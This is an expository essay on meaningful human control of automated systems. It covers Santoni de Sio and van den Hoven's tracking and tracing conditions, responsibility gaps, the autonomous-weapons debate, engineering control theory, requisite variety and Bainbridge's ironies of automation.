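# Design guidelines for human control of automated systems, and the evidence for them

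## What it means to control a system that acts by itself

Meaningful human control is control strong enough to guide a system by human reasons and to make some person fairly answerable for what it does. The term applies to machines that carry out part of a task without waiting for instructions, such as self-driving cars, missile defences and programs that sort job applications. Horowitz and Scharre (2015), in *Meaningful Human Control in Weapon Systems*, describe a simple case that falls short of it. A person sits in a room with a button and a light bulb, and has to press the button every time the bulb goes on. Each press fires a weapon. A human being fires the weapon every single time, and yet this person hardly controls it. (The example is older. Horowitz and Scharre credit it to the philosopher Peter Asaro, and a British campaign group had used a similar one.)

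The person lacks control because they know nothing about the target or what the shot will do, not because a machine carries out the shot. Horowitz and Scharre compare a fighter pilot who fires at an aircraft too far away to see. The pilot may have only seconds to decide, everything the pilot learns about the target comes from sensors and processors, and a computer steers the missile after launch. They still count this as control, because the pilot combines the sensor readings with knowledge of the missile, the possible targets and the wider situation to judge whether the shot is lawful. In their view, a person need not even press a button for each shot. At least 30 countries have defences that can fire by themselves at incoming missiles, rockets or planes when there may be too little time for a person to respond. People control these defences by setting the rules of engagement, deciding when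 to switch the system on, and watching it so that they can switch it off.

### Presence, influence and liability

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018) warn against mistaking presence, causal influence or legal liability for control. Their paper, *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, gives the philosophical account behind most of the later design guidelines.

A person who is present in an automated process, or "in the loop", may be able to change some steps but not the ones that matter morally, or may have too little information or no real options. *Meaningful human control* (Cavalcante Siebert, Lupetti and colleagues, 2021) illustrates this with an imagined hiring program that scores video interviews by facial expression, choice of words and tone of voice. The employer sets the pass mark, and the program lists the candidates for the next round. Neither the employer nor the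 candidates get an explanation of the scores. The employer is in the loop and can make the list longer or shorter, but has little control over what the program treats as a sign of, say, conscientiousness.

Causal influence requires more than being present, but it can still be too little for control. A person's deliberate act may affect the outcome even though the person lacks the psychological capacity to respond in the circumstances or misunderstands what the machine can do. For example, a driver using a car's automation has a working brake, but it is useful only if the driver is watching the road and suspects that the car may miss something. In 2016, a driver died in a car in autonomous mode after the system misidentified a large white truck as sky.

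A legislature can declare somebody liable. Some kinds of liability, such as strict liability, need only a fairly simple causal link between the person and the harm, while criminal responsibility usually also needs knowledge, intention, capacity and opportunity. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven conclude that holding people responsible without the matching control may be unfair and hard to enforce in court. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026) similarly ties legal responsibility for an agent's acts or a machine's failure to which risks were foreseeable and the precautions against them. Strict liability gets victims paid, but whoever pays may not have been able to prevent the harm. According to *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026), a work on AI programs that write and change software, when an organisation overlooks this and a person lacks the authority to halt an action, a view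 of the system's state, the tools to change it or the time to step in, blame falls on whoever was nearest.

### Responsibility gaps and socio-technical systems

A responsibility gap arises when a system causes harm for which nobody can fairly be held responsible. The philosopher Andreas Matthias introduced the term in 2004, and *The AI Criminal Mastermind* (2026) summarizes his reasoning. Manufacturers traditionally answer for defects in their products, but they do not control a machine that acts in ways they cannot foresee, so it is hard to attribute the harm to them. Society must then either ban the machine or accept the gap. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* offers lawyers another option. It grants that unpredictable conduct can break the causal link between a harm and a particular human, but maintains that regulators can still hold the companies they regulate accountable.

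Gaps can also arise when the machine is predictable. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven imagine a weapon whose programmers know its limits very well but feel no responsibility for its use, because they expect military commanders to take the decisions that matter. The commanders accept that responsibility but, with too little training or experience, overestimate the weapon. The programmers therefore have the knowledge that might have prevented harm, while the commanders have the sense of responsibility. Better training might give the commanders both, but better software would not do so by itself.

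This is why researchers treat what people have to control as a socio-technical system, meaning a machine together with the people, surroundings, rules and organisations through which it works. Designers can then change more than the machine. If a self-driving car cannot deal safely with cyclists and pedestrians, engineers can try to improve the car or, in Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven's example, a city can give such cars their own lanes so that they never meet a cyclist. Where a car still needs a driver to supervise it, a licensing authority can train drivers in the supervision it requires.

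Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues doubt that the solutions aviation and medicine have developed through long experience with dangerous technology will carry over easily to AI. AI systems may keep learning after their release, and even their programmers may struggle to explain the systems' behavior. These systems affect people who never chose to use them, such as a pedestrian beside an automated car. They also act with little supervision, so people may notice the harm only afterwards.

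Writers since Matthias have split the responsibility gap into four, which are listed in *AUDITA* (2026), a paper on auditing groups of AI agents. Roughly, there is a culpability gap when nobody deserves the blame, a moral accountability gap when nobody can explain to others why they acted as they did, a public accountability gap when officials cannot give citizens an account of a decision, and an active responsibility gap when nobody along the way feels bound to prevent the harm. A remedy for one gap may do nothing for another. *AUDITA* proposes a record from which investigators can work out afterwards what caused a bad outcome. This addresses culpability and public accountability, but it would not have made the programmers in the weapon example feel more responsible.

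### How the term spread from weapons

The phrase "meaningful human control" first appeared in *Killer Robots* (2013), a critique of British policy by Article 36, a British group that campaigns for legal controls on weapons. The government had promised parliament that weapons would always be under human control. But in a 2011 doctrine note, its defence ministry had written that letting an unmanned aircraft fire based on its own sensors would be only a small technical step and could be entirely legal. The promise and the note are compatible if "human control" means very little. Article 36 pointed out that some human would set certain parameters of the mission even for a fully autonomous weapon, and it added "meaningful" so that this alone would not count as human control.

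For each attack, the group wanted adequate information for the operator and planners, a positive human action to start it, and accountability for its outcome. One attack could include several targets, but control would stop being meaningful if a weapon went on to make several attacks that each needed fresh thought about target and context. Roff and Moyes (2016) later based the case for meaningful control on two premises in *Meaningful Human Control, Artificial Intelligence and Autonomous Weapons*. The first is that people broadly reject the idea of a machine applying force with no human control. The second, which the light bulb example illustrates, is that a person who presses a "fire" button in response to a computer's indication, without clarity or awareness, does not exercise substantive control.

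By May 2014 "meaningful human control" was a major theme of the United Nations talks on autonomous weapons. *The Weaponization of Increasingly Autonomous Technologies* (2014), from the UN's disarmament research institute, UNIDIR, attributes the phrase's appeal partly to the fact that people can use it without technical knowledge. It had no precise definition, but UNIDIR thought this might not matter, since the law of war already forbids "unnecessary suffering" without defining it. Horowitz and Scharre were more concerned that it would be a "pleasant-sounding catchphrase". They also objected to definitions that set the bar too high. Under one proposal, commanders would need full awareness of the target area and a means of calling off an attack under way, but soldiers have fought without perfect awareness since at least the catapult, and a catapult's projectile can't be recalled after launch.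 Their own, less demanding version requires operators to make informed, conscious decisions and to know enough to judge whether the attack is lawful. It also requires the weapon to be properly designed and tested and its operators to be properly trained.

On 21 November 2026, the parties to the UN convention on conventional weapons failed to agree on a mandate to negotiate a binding treaty on autonomous weapons (Jurist, *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons*, 2026). The United States and Russia were among the opponents. A group of government experts will draft an instrument in 2027 and 2028, but states have put off deciding whether it will be binding. The Red Cross still calls for binding rules that preserve meaningful human control. According to Liu and Xu's *Human-controllable AI* (2025), "meaningful human control" has no universally accepted definition.

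Someone specifying a car needs a more precise term than negotiators, who can work with a vague one for years. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven wrote their account for designers as well as policy-makers because, they argue, traffic accidents, health care and the abuse of personal data can affect lives as much as military operations do. Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues list later discussions of the idea for automated vehicles, truck convoys, surgical robots, smart homes, medical diagnosis and social media moderation, and add hiring as a further use. More recently, the term has been applied to AI agents, which are programs that carry out multi-step tasks for a user. *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (2026) argues that the standard is demanding for such agents in ways that the people who first formulated it did not anticipate.

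### Conditions, guidelines and requirements

Distinguishing conditions, guidelines and requirements helps turn the idea of human control into a design. A condition is something that must be true of a system for people to control it. A guideline is an aim for designers that is meant to make the condition true. A requirement is a specific demand that someone can check.

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven set two conditions for human control, tracking and tracing. Tracking requires the system's behaviour to vary with the relevant human reasons and facts. Tracing requires that its behaviour lead back to a person who understands the system and their own responsibility for it. From tracing they draw the guideline that the people in the chain of responsibility should be technically and psychologically capable of their tasks and know that they are responsible. An inspector could not check this guideline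 as it stands. For a car that steers itself under a driver's supervision, a hypothetical requirement that could be checked might be that nobody can switch the system on before passing a test on the situations in which it fails.

A car can meet a design requirement but fail the condition behind it, for example if a driver passes the test and forgets the answers within a year. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven also leave designers to judge, case by case, whose reasons a system should follow and how reliably it must respond to them. Meeting the conditions does not guarantee a good result either, since people can have perfect control of a system and use it for a bad purpose.

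Researchers use these terms loosely. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe their account as a set of design requirements in one place and as "general design guidelines" in another. Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues offer four "actionable properties", which they place somewhere between what to achieve and how to achieve it. All of these are closest to guidelines, because an engineer can aim at them but would have to make them much more specific before anyone could use them as a checklist.

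### Three kinds of evidence

Following a well-argued guideline may still not help. The evidence on whether these guidelines help comes from direct tests, studies of single measures, and accident cases.

To test the guidelines directly, researchers build or assess a system according to them and check whether people are actually in control of it. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* mentions one study that comes close, in which researchers applied the tracking and tracing conditions in interviews with 103 users of Tesla's Autopilot and Full Self-Driving features. Interviews can show whether a car on the road meets the conditions from its users' point of view, but not whether designing for the conditions would have produced a better car, because there is no second car to compare.

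Studies of single measures test one thing that a guideline recommends, such as a training course or a warning signal. An experiment might find, for example, that an earlier warning helps drivers take back control of the car in time. That would be good evidence for the warning but weaker evidence for the guideline, since an engineer who had never heard of meaningful human control might have thought of it too.

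Accident cases are the most vivid of the three. In 2003, early in the Iraq war, the American Patriot air defence system shot down two friendly aircraft and killed the pilots. Horowitz and Scharre cite this as a real example of the concern that a weapon may strike the wrong target and leave no human accountable for the choice. The Patriot case and the 2016 car crash show in some detail how control breaks down, and a theory of control should be able to explain them. They are much weaker evidence that the guidelines would have prevented anything. Anyone who studies an accident already knows that something failed, and can usually find a guideline that fits the failure. Accident reports also leave out the times when an equally bad design did no harm.

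## How two design guidelines follow from a theory of responsibility

The tracking and tracing conditions come from a theory of responsibility for ordinary human actions that the philosophers John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza published in 1998. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven extend that theory to machines and organisations, revise half of it using ideas from the theory of knowledge, and turn the result into advice for designers. Each step adds an assumption that the original theory did not need.

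### Guidance control

Fischer and Ravizza are compatibilists, which means they think people can be responsible for what they do even if all of it has causes in their biology, upbringing and circumstances. Libertarians about free will think responsibility requires a special human power to escape such causes. Sceptics think nobody is ever responsible. A designer can do little with either of these last two views, because handing a decision to a machine may destroy responsibility if it depends on a power that no machine has, and there is no responsibility to preserve if nobody is ever responsible. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven use Fischer and Ravizza's theory as a starting point, "whatever its merits as a theory of responsibility", without trying to settle the dispute.

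According to the theory, people are responsible for an act only if they have guidance control over it. This requires that the mechanism behind the act, meaning the process by which the person decides and acts, be moderately responsive to reasons and be the person's own.

A mechanism is moderately responsive if it enables a person to recognise strong reasons and act on them in a sufficiently broad range of circumstances. For example, an agoraphobic sees someone in the street whom she could rescue without serious risk. She recognises that she ought to help, but she is excused because her phobia makes it extremely hard to go outside. The mechanism does not have to succeed every time, though. A healthy person who walks past the same emergency because he is late for lunch is responsible, since the mechanism behind his choice would have led him to respond to strong reasons in plenty of other circumstances.

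A mechanism is the person's own if she has taken responsibility for it. She has to see, on suitable evidence, that her decisions affect the world and that other people may react to her morally because of those effects. Someone who settles an important matter by tossing a coin cannot control how it lands, but she knows that she chose to rely on chance and cannot blame the coin. A brainwashed person, by contrast, may respond to reasons quite well but has good grounds for denying that the mechanism is hers.

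### From one mind to a system

Some philosophers of mind argue that the tools people think with can form part of their minds. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven borrow this idea. If a car or a weapon is part of the mechanism through which somebody acts, then we can ask the same questions about the person and the machine together that Fischer and Ravizza ask about the person alone.

An automated car does some of the detecting and reacting that the driver used to do. If the driver relies on the car to respond to a child running into the road and it cannot, then the driver and car together do not respond to the child. A designer can accept this without believing that the car is literally part of anyone's mind.

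### Tracking: the wolf, the husky and the snow

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven use Robert Nozick's 1981 account of knowledge to say more exactly what responsiveness means for a machine. Nozick wanted to explain why a true and justified belief can still fall short of knowledge. Suppose you are watching Federer lead Nadal in a Wimbledon final and go to make coffee. Rain stops play, and the BBC switches to a recording of last year's final, in which Federer beat Nadal. You come back, see Federer serving for the match, turn off the television and conclude that he is this year's champion. Play resumes later and he does win. Your belief is true and you had good grounds for it, but you would have believed the same thing if he had lost.

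In Nozick's account, a person knows a proposition P if four conditions hold:

1. P is true.
2. The person believes P.
3. If P were not true, the person would not believe it.
4. If P were true, the person would believe it.

The tennis viewer fails condition 3. Conditions 3 and 4 are subjunctive conditionals, meaning they concern what would happen if the facts were different. The ordinary "if–then" of logic is too weak here, because logicians count such a statement as true whenever its first half is false. For example, on a day when no children are present, the statement "if children are present, the targeting system reports them" is true even if the system is unplugged. Nozick's version is true only if the system would report children if any were present.

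The same conditions expose a fault in an image classifier that Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven take from a 2016 paper by Ribeiro and colleagues. The classifier learned to tell wolves from huskies in photographs by detecting snow, which was in the background of most of the wolf photographs but not the husky photographs. It still gave good results on new photographs of the same sort.

| Photograph | Classifier's label | Correct? |
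|---|---|---|
| Wolf on snow | Wolf | Yes |
| Husky on grass | Husky | Yes |
| Husky on snow | Wolf | No |
| Wolf on grass | Husky | No |

To track wolves, the classifier would have to apply the label "wolf" to wolves, and not to other animals, against many different backgrounds. It fails because it labels the husky on snow a wolf and doesn't label the wolf on grass as one. An engineer who measures accuracy only on photographs like those in the first two rows will never find this fault, so a test for tracking has to vary the animal and the background separately. The classifier does not have to be infallible, and Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven allow for systems that work with probabilities.

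Tracking requires a system to detect the facts and to behave in line with people's moral reasons. In the paper's military example, the people at a target turn out to be young men carrying explosives instead of children. The system must register the difference and change its behaviour as the relevant people's reasons require.

Whether a device tracks anything can also depend on who is using it. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe a cockpit gauge that always shows 10% more fuel than there is. The gauge tracks the fuel level for a crew that knows about the error, but not for a new crew that doesn't. Testing the gauge alone would not show which crew is in danger.

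Their tracking condition requires a decision-making system to respond "demonstrably and verifiably" to the human moral reasons relevant in the circumstances, however many devices and layers of software separate a person from the final effect. The machine does not need a general understanding of morality.

### Tracing: from ownership to a chain of people

Tracing, which replaces ownership, is an idea moral philosophers already apply to drunk drivers. A drunk driver may be unable to control the car when she crashes, but her responsibility traces back to her earlier choice to drink when she knew she would drive. If somebody had secretly drugged her tea, responsibility would trace back to that person instead.

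Modern airliners have collision avoidance systems that can make them swerve. In a split-second emergency, the pilot is normally supposed to defer to the system, although he can override it. Suppose the cockpit does not let a pilot do what he ought to do. In an analysis that van den Hoven first gave in 1998, the pilot is responsible if he could have checked for this beforehand and did not. But he also has to rely on engineers, inspectors and mechanics, who may be responsible if the fault lies in their work. Designers therefore also have a duty to build the system so that its users can make such a check without undue difficulty.

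The tracing condition requires at least one person who designs, programs, operates or deploys the system to understand, or be in a position to understand, two things. The first is what the system can do and what effects its use may have. The second is that others may have legitimate moral reactions towards that person because of those effects. These demands match what Fischer and Ravizza mean by taking responsibility, except that they are looser. Someone who tosses a coin has actually accepted that she is relying on chance, but a person can meet the tracing condition without ever understanding the machine, as long as they are in a position to.

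### Two guidelines and three levels of design

The first "general design guideline", which closely repeats the tracking condition, is to build autonomous systems that can respond to people's relevant moral reasons in a sufficient number of cases. To use it, designers must first decide which people and reasons are relevant, and how responsive the system needs to be. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven suggest that a self-driving car should always comply with the traffic rules and sometimes with the unwritten conventions of the road, but possibly not with one driver's peculiar reading of them. The car can ignore the laws of war. A robot that assists patients should respond more to signs of distress than a robot in a shop.

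The second guideline, drawn from tracing, is that the people along the chain should be capable of their tasks and know that they are responsible. For a car with assisted cruise control, engineers have to decide which driving tasks to assign to the computer and which to leave to the driver. Someone then has to collect psychological and social data on whether drivers are able and motivated to do their share when the car prompts them, because telling drivers in a manual to pay attention does not show that they can.

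Designers can apply the guidelines at three levels:

- **The device.** Engineers make the machine itself more responsive to the relevant reasons.
- **The environment.** Planners remove situations that the machine cannot handle, as with the separate lanes for automated cars.
- **Social and institutional practice.** Authorities and employers change training, licensing and the rules on liability.

The first guideline covers the device and the environment, and the second adds social and institutional practice. The division is not strict, because people are part of a socio-technical system and tracking is required of the whole system. Later work on automated cars therefore includes the requirement that drivers and other human agents be as responsive to reasons as possible, through training and skill. If a car correctly recognises roadworks that it cannot handle and hands control to a driver who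 has no idea what to do, the car has responded to the relevant reason, but the car and driver together have not. Road signs and traffic lights are also part of the system, since they convey the reasons of the officials who put them there.

Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues proposed their four properties to bring the two conditions closer to engineering practice.

### Several people in one system

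In Fischer and Ravizza's theory, the person whose mechanism responds to reasons also owns that mechanism. In a larger system, these roles can fall to different people. A car may satisfy the tracking condition by responding to legislators' reasons, and the tracing condition because one of its engineers understands it and accepts responsibility for it. Neither condition requires the reasons and the responsibility to belong to the same person. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven compare an untraceable system to a brainwashed person, who responds to somebody's reasons but not to her own. An engineer who does not endorse the legislators' reasons is in a similar position. The idea of the extended mind does not solve this problem, because it allows a notebook or a car to count as part of the engineer's mind, but not the other people in the system.

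It may also be too much to expect one person to understand the whole system. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven cite Dan Saxon, a former war crimes prosecutor, who lists six matters that a general would have to consider before deploying an autonomous weapon. These include the weapon's accuracy, whether it could comply with the law where it would be used, whether the enemy could take control of its software, and whether staff could switch it off immediately. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven conclude that official procedures alone will not make commanders able to do this, and that they also need a sound understanding of the technology.

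Even now, the person who fires the weapon does not make most of these judgements. In *Autonomous weapons* (2018), a post on the law blog of the International Committee of the Red Cross, Ekelhof describes a routine mission in which an F-16 pilot bombs a military compound on a night of cloud and heavy rain. Staff at headquarters have already approved the target, estimated the civilian harm and recommended a satellite-guided bomb. The pilot loads the coordinates, flies to where the bomb can reach them and presses a switch at about the moment the computer suggests. The pilot typically never sees the target and does no legal analysis. Drawing on interviews and conversations with more than 50 practitioners, Ekelhof concludes that it may be wrong to ask whether the pilot has meaningful control, and that the better question is how the military organisation ensures it.

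This is a strong objection to any account that looks only at the operator. It is a weaker objection to the tracking condition, which can be met through the reasons of planners and lawyers at headquarters. Tracing is harder to satisfy if each of them knows only one part of the operation. *Lethal autonomous weapon systems (LAWS)* (2025) suggests that collective responsibility may help fill the responsibility gap. That would suit the F-16 mission, but a staff can share the blame for a bad strike even if none of its members could have stopped it. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven ask for an individual because they want somebody who is able and motivated to step in.

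### An unlawful attack under full control

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven imagine a commander who knows that an autonomous weapon cannot comply with the laws of war but uses it anyway to gain a military advantage. They consider this weapon to be under meaningful human control. The attack traces back to the commander, who understands the weapon and is culpable for using it. They argue that the weapon also satisfies the tracking condition because it responds to her reasons and to the battlefield features she wants it to respond to.

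A sane murderer has guidance control over the murder, which is why people blame him. If the theory implied that the attack was out of control, the commander would have an excuse.

Still, the tracking condition refers to "human moral reasons", and a wish for military advantage through an illegal attack is not obviously one of them. Some philosophers argue that tracking has to concern the reasons people really have, not just whatever motivates them. A drug addict responds to his cravings, but he is excused under the theory of guidance control because he cannot respond to the good reasons for stopping. If these philosophers are right, the commander's weapon fails the tracking condition. One way to keep the original verdict is to consider the commander and the weapon together. She could have recognised the legal objection and left the weapon in storage, so together they could respond to the law,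 although the weapon alone could not.

The same move answers much of an objection from Wood (2026), who argues in *Autonomous and AI-enabled systems* that tracking requires too much of machines. In his example, an office thermostat set to 72°F (22°C) runs the heating without responding to any moral reason. If the room is too cold for a colleague who comes to a meeting with a medical condition, the thermostat cannot detect that it should be warmer. Wood thinks the thermostat is still under control and its owner has simply forgotten a duty. He says this would hold even if the owner could change the setting only in the early morning.

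If tracking applies to the owner and thermostat together, there is little to disagree about in the ordinary case, since the owner can respond to the colleague's illness by turning the dial. The early-morning thermostat is more difficult, because a reason may arise when it is too late for anyone to act on it. For weapons, Wood proposes limiting the place, time and type of target in advance, which resembles what the first guideline recommends for the environment. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven would accept this only where the environment is predictable enough. They deny that people control a weapon that starts attacks unsupervised in an unstructured environment.

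### Fair blame and fewer accidents

Guidance control is a test of whether somebody is responsible, and meeting it does not guarantee fewer accidents. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven expect tracing to prevent harm as well, because it is meant to ensure that someone is always able and motivated to prevent bad outcomes. This is a prediction about psychology, and they cite work suggesting that people who depend on computers feel less responsible for their decisions. That work does not show that restoring the feeling prevents accidents. The prediction also goes beyond the tracing condition, which requires only that someone be in a position to understand.

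Two American military accidents show that answerability is sometimes not enough to prevent harm, though they cannot show how often it does prevent it. Cummings, a robotics professor and former Navy fighter pilot, describes both in Technology and Society's *Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (2019). In 1999, an American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade instead of a supply warehouse about 500 yards away, killing three journalists. The coordinates were wrong, partly because of faulty maps, and the review process missed the error. This happened even though Cummings considers the line of accountability in such decisions quite clear. In 1994, American fighter pilots over northern Iraq mistook two US Army helicopters for Iraqi ones and shot them down, killing all 26 people on board. The pilots had identified the targets themselves, and one investigation counted 130 human errors that contributed.

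Tracking is more directly connected to safety. A wolf classifier that relies on the animal's features will make fewer mistakes in new surroundings than one that relies on snow in the background, and the same should hold for a pedestrian classifier that relies on the features of pedestrians. But better tracking does nothing to prevent deliberate harm, and it makes a weapon more useful to a commander with bad aims.

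Cummings goes further and argues that if autonomous targeting ever proved better than human targeting, there would be an obligation to use it. Giving the operator more control at the moment of firing could then lead to more deaths. That is a problem for accounts that require a person to approve each attack shortly before it happens. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven reject that requirement because they think people can control an outcome from a distance in space and time. Testing is needed to find out whether a given arrangement is also safer.

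### The complaint that the concept is too vague

*Moving Beyond Semantics on Autonomous Weapons*, a later article by Ekelhof, says of meaningful human control that "nobody knows what the concept actually means in practice". Cummings calls the term ill-defined and "possibly a red herring", because it could mean launching a weapon from thousands of miles away or watching the weapon until impact. The Lieber Institute's *How Meaningful is “Meaningful Human Control” in LAWS Regulation?* notes that one early paper shifts from one use of the term to another that is close to a test for which weapons to prohibit. A contributor to the early debate later described meaningful human control as a matter of processes and rules instead of physical control.

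The phrase "meaningful human control" can be read in several ways. "Meaningful" may describe the control, or the humans who are fit to exercise it, such as a radiologist rather than a passer-by. The human might be a designer, an operator, a government or a person affected by the system. For example, a pedestrian who can no longer catch a driver's eye has lost some control over the situation, although she never operated the car. What the human controls might be the training data, the inputs or the outputs.

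Roff and Moyes treat "meaningful" mainly as a sign that the concept still needs a shared definition. In their view, the term was vague from the start, which left negotiators room for discussion. That is not much help to designers, who need an actual definition. Amoroso and Tamburrini, in *Toward a Normative Model of Meaningful Human Control over Weapons Systems*, try to supply one from ethics and law. Calvert (2025), in *Principles and Framework for the Operationalisation of Meaningful Human Control*, proposes operational principles to make the diverging uses of the term consistent.

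Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven's conditions answer the charge fairly well. The wolf and husky case shows that designers can use them to identify a specific fault and find a test for it. Much of the vagueness is now in the words "relevant" and "sufficient", where a design team can at least see that it has a decision to make. But deciding may not always be possible. Kozlovski (2025), in *Reasons underdetermination in meaningful human control*, argues that cases in which the reasons do not settle what to do are a challenge for both tracking and tracing. For example, a hospital might have to choose between two treatments whose benefits are too different to compare. A program could pass the case to a doctor, but the doctor's reasons would not settle the choice either.

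Cummings would replace meaningful human control with "meaningful human certification". People would approve the targets and the conditions of attack beforehand, and manufacturers and armed forces would have to prove in rigorous tests that the weapon performs better than humans in similar circumstances. This proposal is closer to the two guidelines than its name suggests, because the tracking condition also requires responsiveness that someone can verify. But certification is reliable only if the test is sound, and the snow detector would pass a test that used the wrong photographs.

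### One concept for several purposes

Another objection is that, although human control can be made precise, people want it for different purposes, which call for different designs. A discussion of weapons on Just Security, a website on law and national security, already listed three concerns that any definition should address: gaps in accountability, people off-loading moral responsibility for killing, and weapons running out of control. A broader list for automated decisions has five purposes.

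| Purpose of human control | Where the people should be |
|---|---|
| Safety and precision | Wherever evidence shows that they reduce errors |
| Responsibility | At any stage, if the assignment is clear and they know enough to answer for the result |
| Dignity | At the last step before a machine kills or makes another grave decision |
| Consent and democratic say | Among those affected, with enough information to object |
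| Trust in an institution | Wherever the public can see them, even if they change nothing |

These can conflict. An anti-missile system may be safest if nobody has to approve each shot, but someone who thinks that only a human may decide to kill will want a person to approve each one. Adding a safety driver to an automated car might reassure pedestrians without preventing any crashes.

The best reply is that the two guidelines tell designers to work out the relevant reasons for each context, which can include safety, consent and clear responsibility, and were never meant to prescribe the human's position in the system. A hospital and an air force may then follow the same guidelines and end up with very different arrangements. This reply works well for safety and responsibility, the purposes Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven had in mind. It does not address the objection that a machine should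 never decide to kill, however well it tracks human reasons. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven list that objection early in their paper, but their account leaves open the possibility of highly autonomous weapons under meaningful human control.

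## What engineering theories of control add

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven started from theories of responsibility and knowledge. Engineers have a separate theory of control, which concerns how to keep a process within limits despite outside disturbances. It does not deal with blame, and it applies equally to a thermostat, an autopilot and a person at a control panel.

### The feedback loop

Engineers call whatever steers a process its controller. A controller measures the state of the process, compares the measurement with a goal, acts to reduce the difference, and measures again. *Engineering a Safer World*, a book by the safety engineer Leveson (2016), gives four conditions for controlling a process:

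1. Goal: the controller has a goal, such as a room temperature of 20°C.
2. Action: the controller can affect the state of the process, for example by switching on the heating.
3. Model: the controller is or contains a model of the process. For a thermostat, this may be no more than the built-in assumption that heating makes a cold room warmer.
4. Observability: the controller can find out what state the process is in.

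The person with the button and the light bulb meets the action condition but not the model and observability conditions.

Many accidents happen because the controller's model is wrong. The captain of the ferry *Herald of Free Enterprise* left the mooring thinking the doors to the car deck were shut. The Mars Polar Lander's software treated sensor noise as a sign that the spacecraft had landed, and shut down the engines during the descent. Observability can also fail. In several major accidents, including the one at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, the control panel indicated that a valve had moved when the system had registered only the command to move it.

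Time lags make control harder. A signal takes time to reach the machinery, the process takes time to respond, and a sensor may take readings only at intervals. The controller therefore has to estimate what has happened since the last reading.

A person who supervises an automatic controller needs a model of the process and a model of the automation. For example, a driver has to know what the traffic is doing and what the car is about to do in response.

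A system can also go out of control when every part works as its designers intended. At a chemical plant in England, programmers had been told to make the computer respond to any fault by sounding an alarm and leaving all the controls as they were. A signal indicated low oil in a gearbox just after catalyst had gone into the reactor, when the computer had only begun to increase the flow of cooling water. The computer sounded the alarm and left the water at a low flow, so the reactor overheated and its contents escaped into the air. The plant lacked a rule connecting the catalyst valve to the water valve. *Engineering a Safer World* therefore treats safety as a property of whole systems, since even a reliable valve is safe or unsafe depending on what surrounds it.

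Wahlström and Rollenhagen (2013) apply nearly the same four conditions to safety management, where the controller is an organisation. They replace the goal with a "preference function", which ranks possible outcomes. For a company that has to weigh safety against cost, this is more suitable than a single target.

### Requisite variety

The four conditions do not specify how many different actions a controller needs. The British psychiatrist W. Ross Ashby, who wrote *An Introduction to Cybernetics* (1956), addressed this with his law of requisite variety. Variety here means the number of different states something can be in. Principia Cybernetica Web's *The Law of Requisite Variety* gives the law as:

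V(E) ≥ V(D) − V(R) − K

V(D) is the variety of the disturbances, V(R) is the variety of the controller's responses, and V(E) is the variety that remains in the outcomes. K is the variety that buffers, such as insulation, remove without any action by the controller. Variety is measured in bits, so two states count as 1 bit and four states as 2.

For example, suppose the weather would leave an unheated room at one of four temperatures, and the heater is either off or adds 10°C.

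| Room without heating | Heater off | Heater on |
|---|---|---|
| 5°C | 5°C | 15°C |
| 10°C | 10°C | 20°C |
| 15°C | 15°C | 25°C |
| 20°C | 20°C | 30°C |

At best, the owner can keep the room at either 15°C or 20°C, depending on the weather. This matches the formula, since 2 bits of weather minus 1 bit of heater leaves 1 bit, or two temperatures. To have 20°C in all weathers, the owner could buy a heater with four settings. Or, if insulation kept the unheated room at either 10°C or 20°C, the on-off heater would be enough.

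The law assumes that the same response to two different disturbances leads to two different outcomes, which is true of the heater but not of every system. The Principia Cybernetica Web page mentions a bacterium that copes with a complex environment using only two actions, moving at random either faster or slower. *The Status of Requisite Variety* (Dewhurst, 1991) calls the concept a limited tautology and warns that people who treat it as an empirical truth may miss ways to design a good controller. A car that can pull over safely, for instance, can use that one response for fog, a broken sensor or a confusing junction. The law therefore does not prove that a supervisor needs a separate control for every hazard. It is more useful as a reminder that designers can reduce the disturbances instead of adding responses, as a city does when it gives automated cars their own lanes.

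### Levels of automation

People and machines can divide the work of a control loop in many ways, and engineers often describe the division as a level. Calvert reviews scales of these levels for cars, weapons and surgical robots. The scale for cars runs from 0, where the driver does everything, to 5. The scale for surgical robots has the same range, but its numbers mean different things. At level 4, a car drives itself with no more than distant human monitoring, while a surgical robot carries out a whole operation under human supervision.

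A single number also doesn't show which steps the machine performs. Controlling something involves gathering information, analysing it, deciding and acting, and a designer can automate each of these to a different degree. The hiring program analyses the video interviews by itself but leaves the final choice to the employer. Another program might only transcribe the interviews but reject candidates without asking anyone. It is not obvious which is more automated. Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues reject a single scale for similar reasons, saying that it lacks context and ignores differences in function.

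The lesson for designers is to decide who does what at each step and in each set of circumstances. Calvert describes a proposal of this kind by Amoroso and Tamburrini for weapons. They distinguish three policies: a person can set the limits within which the weapon operates, control every critical event, or monitor the weapon and intervene when necessary. If–then rules determine the human action required from the mission, the place and the weapon's expected performance, so the same weapon could need close control in a city and much less at sea.

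### Bainbridge's ironies

In many of these arrangements, somebody has to watch the machine and take over if it fails. In *Ironies of Automation*, the psychologist Bainbridge (1983) explains why people do this badly, drawing mainly on industrial plants, with some examples from aircraft. Designers may automate a plant because they consider its operators unreliable. The operators can then be left with an arbitrary collection of tasks that the designers did not know how to automate and that nobody has planned for.

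Taking over requires skills that fade without practice. An experienced operator brings a process smoothly to a new level with few actions, while a beginner makes it swing back and forth around the target. After a long period of only watching, the experienced operator may perform like a beginner, even though takeovers happen when something has gone wrong and the job demands more skill than usual. The operator also needs an up-to-date picture of the process. Operators who controlled plants by hand sometimes arrived 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for the process, but someone who has to take over suddenly has no time for this.

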